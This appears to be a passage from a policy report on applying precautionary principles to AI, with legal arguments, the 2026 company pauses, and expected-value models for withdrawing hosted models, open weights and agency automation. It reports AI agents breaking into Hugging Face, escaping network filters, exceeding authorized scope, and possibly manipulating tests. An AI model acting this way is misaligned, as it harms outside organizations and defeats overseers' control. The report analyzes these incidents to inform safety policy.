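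In another case that Druzin and his colleagues cite, islanders complained that Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas. The Committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government that has done little about AI could also argue that it still has time.

Even if states have a duty, its content is vague. Druzin and his colleagues think it includes continuing to assess the risks, passing laws on matters such as licensing and supervision, and cooperating with other states. They leave the form of regulation open, and courts usually give states some choice in how to meet their duties, so a state with only a disclosure law might claim that it complies.

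At one point they go much further and propose keeping AI products off the market until developers "fully understand" the products' potential adverse effects, a standard hardly any technology could meet. They concede that reversing the burden of proof doesn't yet have enough international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice also declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing that burden.

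The case that international law *permits* precaution is stronger. The WTO's Appellate Body has accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. A country that restricted imports of dangerous AI products could cite the Body's rulings in its defence, even if it had no obligation to act.

### The case against precautionary AI rules

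The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (ITIF) argued in 2019 that precaution would hold back AI for the sake of "hypothetical worst-case scenarios". It listed ten drawbacks, including slower development, higher prices, less economic growth and weaker competition with China. Several overlap, since slower development is one cause of slower growth, but all of them count as harms of taking precautions against a danger that turns out not to be real.

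ITIF defines the precautionary principle as requiring developers to prove that a technology is harmless. None of the commitments in the table requires such proof, so ITIF's criticism applies better to the proposal to wait until developers fully understand their products. ITIF also objects to strict regulation short of a ban, and that objection would cover much of the EU AI Act.

One of its recommendations is to hold AI and humans to the same standard of performance. This is reasonable for many individual uses. If a self-driving car causes half as many deaths per kilometre as human drivers, banning it would lead to more deaths. But average performance doesn't measure the risk of many failures at once. A faulty update could affect a million cars on the same morning, while it's very unlikely that a million drivers would all make the same mistake at once.

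Bronwyn Howell's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that governments designed their precautionary rules for older "big data" systems and that these rules suit large language models badly. Howell recommends regulating specific applications case by case. She also criticizes a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025.

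Case-by-case rules avoid the difficulty Kaivanto sees in listing everything a general-purpose model might do. But they apply only once somebody has chosen an application, so they don't cover accidents that happen while a company is still training or testing a model.

The legal scholar John McGinnis would postpone regulation of existential risk until regulators know more. Waiting makes sense only if the knowledge arrives in time and regulators can still use it. Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, accepts that AI meets the precautionary principle's harm condition but doubts that it meets the knowledge condition. It also thinks that applying the principle would not make weighing risks and benefits any more certain.

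### The pauses of 2026

Companies held back some of their AI work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, AI agents (programs that do long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI realized on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

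Anthropic's pause also followed incidents. In July, the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

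Another OpenAI decision was more precautionary. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI acted on a possibility instead of waiting for proof, though it had the July attack as a warning. In September it confirmed the Critical rating and began releasing the model with restrictions on its cybersecurity abilities.

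On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) also reports that the pause followed incidents, but connects it with ones from the summer.

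Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This is the clearest case of acting before harm reached the public, though months of incidents with other models had already shown why such a result mattered.

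Judging when a pause should end is harder. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI will resume training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, but outsiders can't check a company's confidence. A more specific condition would be 3,000 independent test runs without an escape. A model with a true escape rate of one in 1,000 runs would have only about a 5% chance of passing. But the result is informative only if the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, and Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

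In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Of these, Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

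Outside evaluators could check whether a company has met its conditions for ending a pause, provided the company sets those conditions before it wants to resume. But they can't stop competitors from racing ahead, so they don't solve the problem that led Anthropic to drop its earlier pledge.

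## Applying the versions to three AI deployment decisions

The companies that paused their AI work in 2026 could resume it later. Other decisions about AI are harder to reverse, and how much harder depends largely on the form of deployment. A company can offer a model through its own servers or publish the model's *weights*, the numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run a copy. A public agency can hand its casework to an AI system and let its trained staff leave. Someone applying a precautionary principle to any of these decisions has to ask what people could undo, who would have to undo it, how difficult or expensive that would be, and what they would lose by not deploying the system.

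### What the chance of withdrawal is worth

The earlier two-period example needs only a small extension. An activity brings benefits of 10 in each period and has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150. The expected value is 5 from starting now and 9 from waiting one period to learn whether the activity is safe.

Now suppose the activity is an AI deployment that its operator may be able to withdraw after the first period. If the operator catches a harm and withdraws the deployment in time, the loss is 20 instead of 150, but the deployment yields no benefit in the second period. Let *r*, the withdrawal chance, be the probability that the operator does this when the deployment is harmful.

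| What happens | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The deployment is safe | 0.9 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| It is harmful and the operator withdraws it in time | 0.1r | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| It is harmful and the operator doesn't | 0.1(1 − r) | 10 + 10 − 150 = −130 |

Multiplying each result by its probability and adding them up gives

18 − r − 13(1 − r) = 5 + 12r

Starting now is therefore worth 5 if withdrawal never works and 17 if it always does. It beats waiting when 5 + 12*r* is greater than 9, that is, when *r* is above one third.

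That comparison assumes that waiting is certain to provide the answer. If waiting provides no new information, it is worth 0, as before, so starting now is better at every value of *r*, even zero. Anyone who wants a delay should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn from it. If waiting has an 80% chance of providing the answer, it is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, and starting now is better if *r* is above 18%.

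The more likely a deployment is to cause harm, the higher the chance of withdrawal must be for starting now to be better than waiting. If *p* is the chance of harm and *r* is the chance of withdrawal, starting now is worth 20 − 150*p* + 120*pr*, and waiting to learn whether the deployment is harmful is worth 10(1 − *p*).

| Chance of harm | Withdrawal chance needed if waiting reveals the truth | Withdrawal chance needed if waiting teaches nothing |
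|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | 33% | None |
| 20% | 75% | 42% |
| 30% | 89% | 69% |

Nobody can look up *r*, but breaking it into steps makes it easier to estimate. Somebody has to notice the harm, somebody with authority has to decide to stop, the operator has to be able to cut off use, and all this has to happen early enough to limit the damage. If each step has a 75% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, *r* is only about 32%, which is slightly too low in the original example.

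### Offering a model through the company's servers

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can stop everyone from using it. Anthropic did this in June 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check people's nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

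The suspension is good evidence that a company can cut off a widely used hosted model within hours, but much weaker evidence about the other steps. The government acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of the model's safeguards, so nobody had to detect a harm that was already spreading among users. The model was only three days old, and losing it would have been much harder for a hospital that had relied on it for three years. Withdrawing a model also doesn't take back what it has already produced. Someone who had used Fable 5 to find a flaw in a bank's software on 10 June would still have known about it on 13 June.

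Customers were among those who lost out when Fable 5 became unavailable. Vercel, which gives software developers access to many AI models, announced that it did not know "if or when" the model would return. Its customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which made the loss easier to bear. The new filter that Anthropic trained to get Fable 5 back into use has a lasting drawback. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

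Whether the suspension prevented any harm is disputed. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If those results are right, the suspension removed very little danger. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't easily compare the two sides' evidence.

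The calculation should also include mistaken withdrawals. Suppose someone permanently withdraws a safe deployment after the first period with probability *f*. That loses a benefit of 10, and the deployment is safe in 90% of cases, so starting now is worth 5 + 12r − 9f. If *f* is 20%, *r* has to be above 48%, instead of 33%, to justify starting now. A mistake that is soon corrected loses much less. If each period is a year, a 19-day suspension loses about 0.5 of the 10.

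In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow way around the safeguards shouldn't be grounds for "recalling" a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers, because perfect safeguards don't seem possible yet. This is a version of Sunstein's complaint about strong principles. The objection is somewhat persuasive against a rule requiring full withdrawal for any known weakness, but much less so against a rule based on how much the weakness adds to what people can already do.

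Anthropic has since begun drafting such a rule with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each weakness by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale could reduce mistaken withdrawals and speed up justified ones. The company can also withdraw one ability and leave the rest, because an older model answers when the new filter blocks a request to Fable 5.

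Refusing to launch the model would have meant losing all of its uses, including helping programmers find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Because a hosted model is relatively easy to withdraw, the danger must be more serious to justify that loss than it would for a technology nobody can recall.

### A test that reached outside the company

The July attack on Hugging Face shows what can happen to *r* when nobody notices the harm. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran on OpenAI's own systems, and the one mainly responsible for the attack was for internal use only. In principle, OpenAI could have stopped the test at any moment.

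OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in a training run first got unintended access to the internet on 26 May, and that an internal team noticed some forbidden access late that month. But the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realize how much the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI connected the two on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

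OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face and asked it to cancel the stolen credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned through this contact that it was responsible, and that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and begun repairs before OpenAI knew there was anything to switch off.

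Hugging Face could undo much of the damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, and found no sign of tampering with the public models. But it could not delete an intruder's copies of private data. OpenAI reports that some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset, where other people could have downloaded it.

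Losses like these affect the 20 in the formula as well as *r*. If a harm costs 100 even when the operator catches it in time, starting now is worth only 5 + 4*r*, which is at most 9 even if withdrawal is certain to work, so waiting is at least as good. An operator should therefore estimate how much damage a system could do before anyone stops it, as well as how likely someone is to stop it.

For a hosted model, the weakest step is probably noticing the harm. Suppose that once someone notices it, there is a 90% chance that the company decides to stop, a 99% chance that it can cut off access, and an 80% chance that this comes early enough. If the chance of noticing is 60%, *r* is about 43% and launching is worth 10.1. If it is 40%, *r* is about 29% and launching is worth 8.4, less than waiting. After the attack, OpenAI decided to spend more on monitoring its models' reasoning, which is a way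 to improve this step and would help much more than a faster off switch.

The attack also makes testing harder to distinguish from deployment, because none of the affected companies had agreed to take part in the test. A precautionary principle that applies only when a model goes on sale would not have covered the attack.

### Publishing a model's weights

A developer that publishes weights can take down its own download page, but it can't delete other people's copies. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer releases the weights, its options to monitor use, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model are "lost permanently". A government could still forbid companies to use the model, which might reduce harms from careless businesses but would do little to stop a criminal with a copy on a private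 machine.

For deliberate misuse, then, *r* is close to zero. In the example, publishing now is worth about 5 and waiting to learn is worth 9.

However, refusing to release a model openly loses several benefits that AISI lists. People can run open models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular jobs, and do safety research that requires access to the weights. They can also rely on a model that no provider can change or discontinue, which the Fable 5 suspension gave them a reason to value. A regulator sees the ability to withdraw a model as useful, but a customer may see it as a risk of losing access without warning.

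During the July attack, Hugging Face needed an open model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The hosted models it tried had refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim's investigation from an attack. It ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) notes that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open models at the time. Such a ban might have reduced some attacks, but it could also have left defenders without this tool.

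How much harm a release adds depends partly on what people can already download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability. A company that publishes a model as good as the best closed ones may therefore give the public those abilities only about four months early, and publishing a model no better than existing open ones may add hardly any harm.

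But the gap varies widely around this average. On AISI's tests of cyberattack skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on a long simulated attack. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap for its successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months. The Decoder reports that the British and American institutes found another open model, Kimi K3, far behind the leading American models on such tasks, though it helped with attacks without objection. By December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to computing power. A regulator should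 use the gap for the ability that worries her rather than the average.

The lag reduces the benefits of a release as well as the harms, which people who use it to defend a release often forget. Suppose an equally good open model would appear four months later anyway, and that both the harms and the benefits of such models are spread evenly over three years. This release then accounts for about 11% of each. Publishing now is worth about 0.6 instead of 5, and waiting is worth about 1 instead of 9, so the decision matters less but waiting is still better.

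The argument works only if other models could more easily cause the same harm than provide the same benefit. Let *h* be the share of the harm that would not happen without this release, and *b* the share of the benefit. Publishing now is worth 20*b* − 15*h* and waiting is worth 9*b*, provided the company would hold back a model it knew to be harmful. So publishing now is better when *h* is less than about 73% of *b*. A small model for translating medical advice into a neglected language would probably pass this test, because criminals already have better tools but patients don't. A model that is far ahead of others only at breaking into computers would probably fail it.

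Each developer can also cite other developers' releases to play down its own. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot and Mistral released the weights of new models in the same week. Each company could truthfully say that the other's release made its own less important, but the two releases together still matter.

Waiting can reduce the harm as well as reveal it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed systems to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Suppose nobody learns whether publication is harmful, but a period of repairs lowers the possible loss from 150 to 40. Publishing in the second period is then worth 10 − (0.1 × 40) = 6, compared with 5 for publishing at once. This is an exception to the earlier result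 that waiting is pointless when nobody learns anything from it.

The developer can often host the model first and publish it later. If hosting provides 7 of the 10 units of benefit in the first period, and the developer publishes only if it sees no harm, this plan is worth 2 + 12*r*. It beats publishing at once when *r* is above 25%, and it beats waiting when *r* is above 58%. But hosting reveals only the harms that occur with the safeguards in place. AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so the developer should test a copy with that training undone before publishing.

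### Handing over an agency's casework

Suppose a public agency has 200 trained staff who decide disability claims. It plans to let an AI system make the decisions and not to replace anyone who leaves. Managers could turn the software off in an afternoon. They could reopen wrongly rejected claims and pay what people were owed, if the agency had kept proper records. But they couldn't give back a home that someone lost while going without payments, and they couldn't decide new claims by hand once the trained staff had left.

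The withdrawal chance therefore falls as staff leave. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that intervention in AI in general can come too late to work. If *r* starts at 90% and falls by a fifth each year, and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the value of starting now depends on how long it takes to discover a harm.

| Year in which the harm comes to light | Withdrawal chance | Value of starting now | Better choice |
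|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 13.6 | Start now |
| 2 | 58% | 11.9 | Start now |
| 3 | 46% | 10.5 | Start now |
| 4 | 37% | 9.4 | Start now |
| 5 | 29% | 8.5 | Wait |
| 6 | 24% | 7.8 | Wait |

The answer changes if mistakes would take more than about four and a half years to notice. If the likely mistakes are obvious ones, such as rejecting everyone with a foreign address, complaints should reveal them well before then, and the agency can start. If the system slowly gets worse at judging a rare illness, the pattern may take longer than that to notice, and the agency should wait for better tests. The agency will face both kinds of mistake, so it shouldn't choose *r* based only on the kind it would catch first.

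By the sixth year, stopping may also have become the worse option for claimants. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 2% of valid claims, but turning it off would delay every claim by eight months while the agency trained new staff. Most managers would keep it running and try to repair it, which would make the handover permanent in practice without anyone having decided that it should be.

One remedy is to keep some of the trained staff in reserve. If 60% stay indefinitely, *r* never falls below 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, and starting now is worth at least 11.5 before the cost of the reserve. That is at least 2.5 more than waiting is worth, so the reserve is worth having if it costs less than 2.5 in total. But the departures that make the decision hard to undo may also be the source of the savings. If the whole benefit of 10 per period comes from saved salaries, keeping 60% of the staff gives up 6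 of it each period.

A pilot avoids much of this conflict. The agency could give the system one region, or only the simplest claims, and keep its staff in practice on the rest. Comparing the system's decisions with the staff's would also help the agency notice mistakes. Having a few people approve the system's decisions would be a poor substitute. Kolt and colleagues warn that manual oversight may not work when AI operates on a large scale, and that regulators may need automated checks despite their flaws. These checks could find errors, but they wouldn't keep staff able to take over.

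Refusing the handover would do harm here too. Claimants may already wait months for a decision, and some will lose their homes or die before they get one. If the agency can't recruit, its staff will shrink even without AI, and the fair comparison is then between a handover and a service that gets slower every year.

### What each version recommends

The table shows how the main versions apply to the three decisions. It treats the Rio version as if governments had extended it beyond the environment, and uses Kaivanto's method as the error-cost model.

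| Version | Hosted model | Published weights | Agency casework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Silent on whether to launch; lack of proof doesn't excuse skipping cost-effective monitoring | Silent on whether to publish; contested: whether holding back is cost-effective | Silent on the handover; lack of proof doesn't excuse skipping a cost-effective reserve |
| Wingspread | The company must justify the launch; silent on how much proof it needs | The developer must justify publication; silent on how much proof it needs | The agency must justify the handover; silent on how to weigh existing delays |
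| Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle | Launch if withdrawal is likely to work; contested: *r* | Hold back while useful tests continue; contested: how much harm the release adds | Keep the ability to go back; silent on how much to pay |
| Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle | Take special precautions if the worst case is catastrophic; contested: what the worst case is | The same, with more reason for caution because nobody can recall the copies | Silent, unless failure could be catastrophic |
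| Error-cost model | Silent on general-purpose models; for a single use, contested: the cost of each mistake | Silent on general-purpose models | Usually run a pilot; contested: the cost of each mistake and the quality of the tests |
| Where the versions that apply agree | Monitor use and keep withdrawal working | Test a copy without safeguards first | Try it on a small scale and keep staff who can take over |

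The error-cost model can be applied to the agency using figures from the same example. Permanently blocking a safe system loses 20, while allowing a harmful one loses 130 − 120*r* compared with blocking it. A missed harm is therefore between 0.5 and 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on *r*. With good tests (a discriminability of 1), the decision falls in Kaivanto's amber zone for any *r*, so the agency should gather evidence before deciding. With very poor tests (0.2), the decision falls in the green zone once *r* is above roughly a quarter. The agency would then be going ahead largely because its tests were uninformative, which is a good reason to improve them first.

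The versions differ most on publishing a model that is no more capable than the ones people can already download. Under Wingspread, the developer still carries the burden of proof, while under Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm, there is little reason to make sacrifices to keep the ability to prevent a harm that other models have already made possible. The versions differ less on publishing a model that is clearly better at cyberattacks than existing models. Rio leaves the decision open, but Wingspread and both of Sunstein's principles give the developer reason to hold back, at least until defenders have had time to prepare.

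### Common misuses

- **Calling a deployment reversible because it has an off switch.** OpenAI could have stopped its agents in July, but for more than a week it didn't know that they were attacking another company.
- **Treating one successful withdrawal as proof that the next will work.** Fable 5 had been available for three days, and its users had other models to turn to.
- **Assuming that nothing irreversible can happen before release.** A test can affect outsiders if the system has a way to reach them.
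- **Estimating the withdrawal chance once.** The agency's figure was 90% on the first day and 24% six years later. A review every year, with a minimum number of trained staff, would show when the original reasons for starting no longer hold.
- **Saying "someone else will release it anyway" about the harm but not the benefit.** If another model really is a full substitute, the public loses little by waiting for it.
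- **Treating refusal as the option with no victims.** Someone whose claim is still in the queue, or a company that can't investigate an attack, also suffers a harm, and it may be just as permanent.
- **Keeping withdrawal possible but never practising it.** An agency can find out whether its staff could take over by having them decide every claim by hand for a week.
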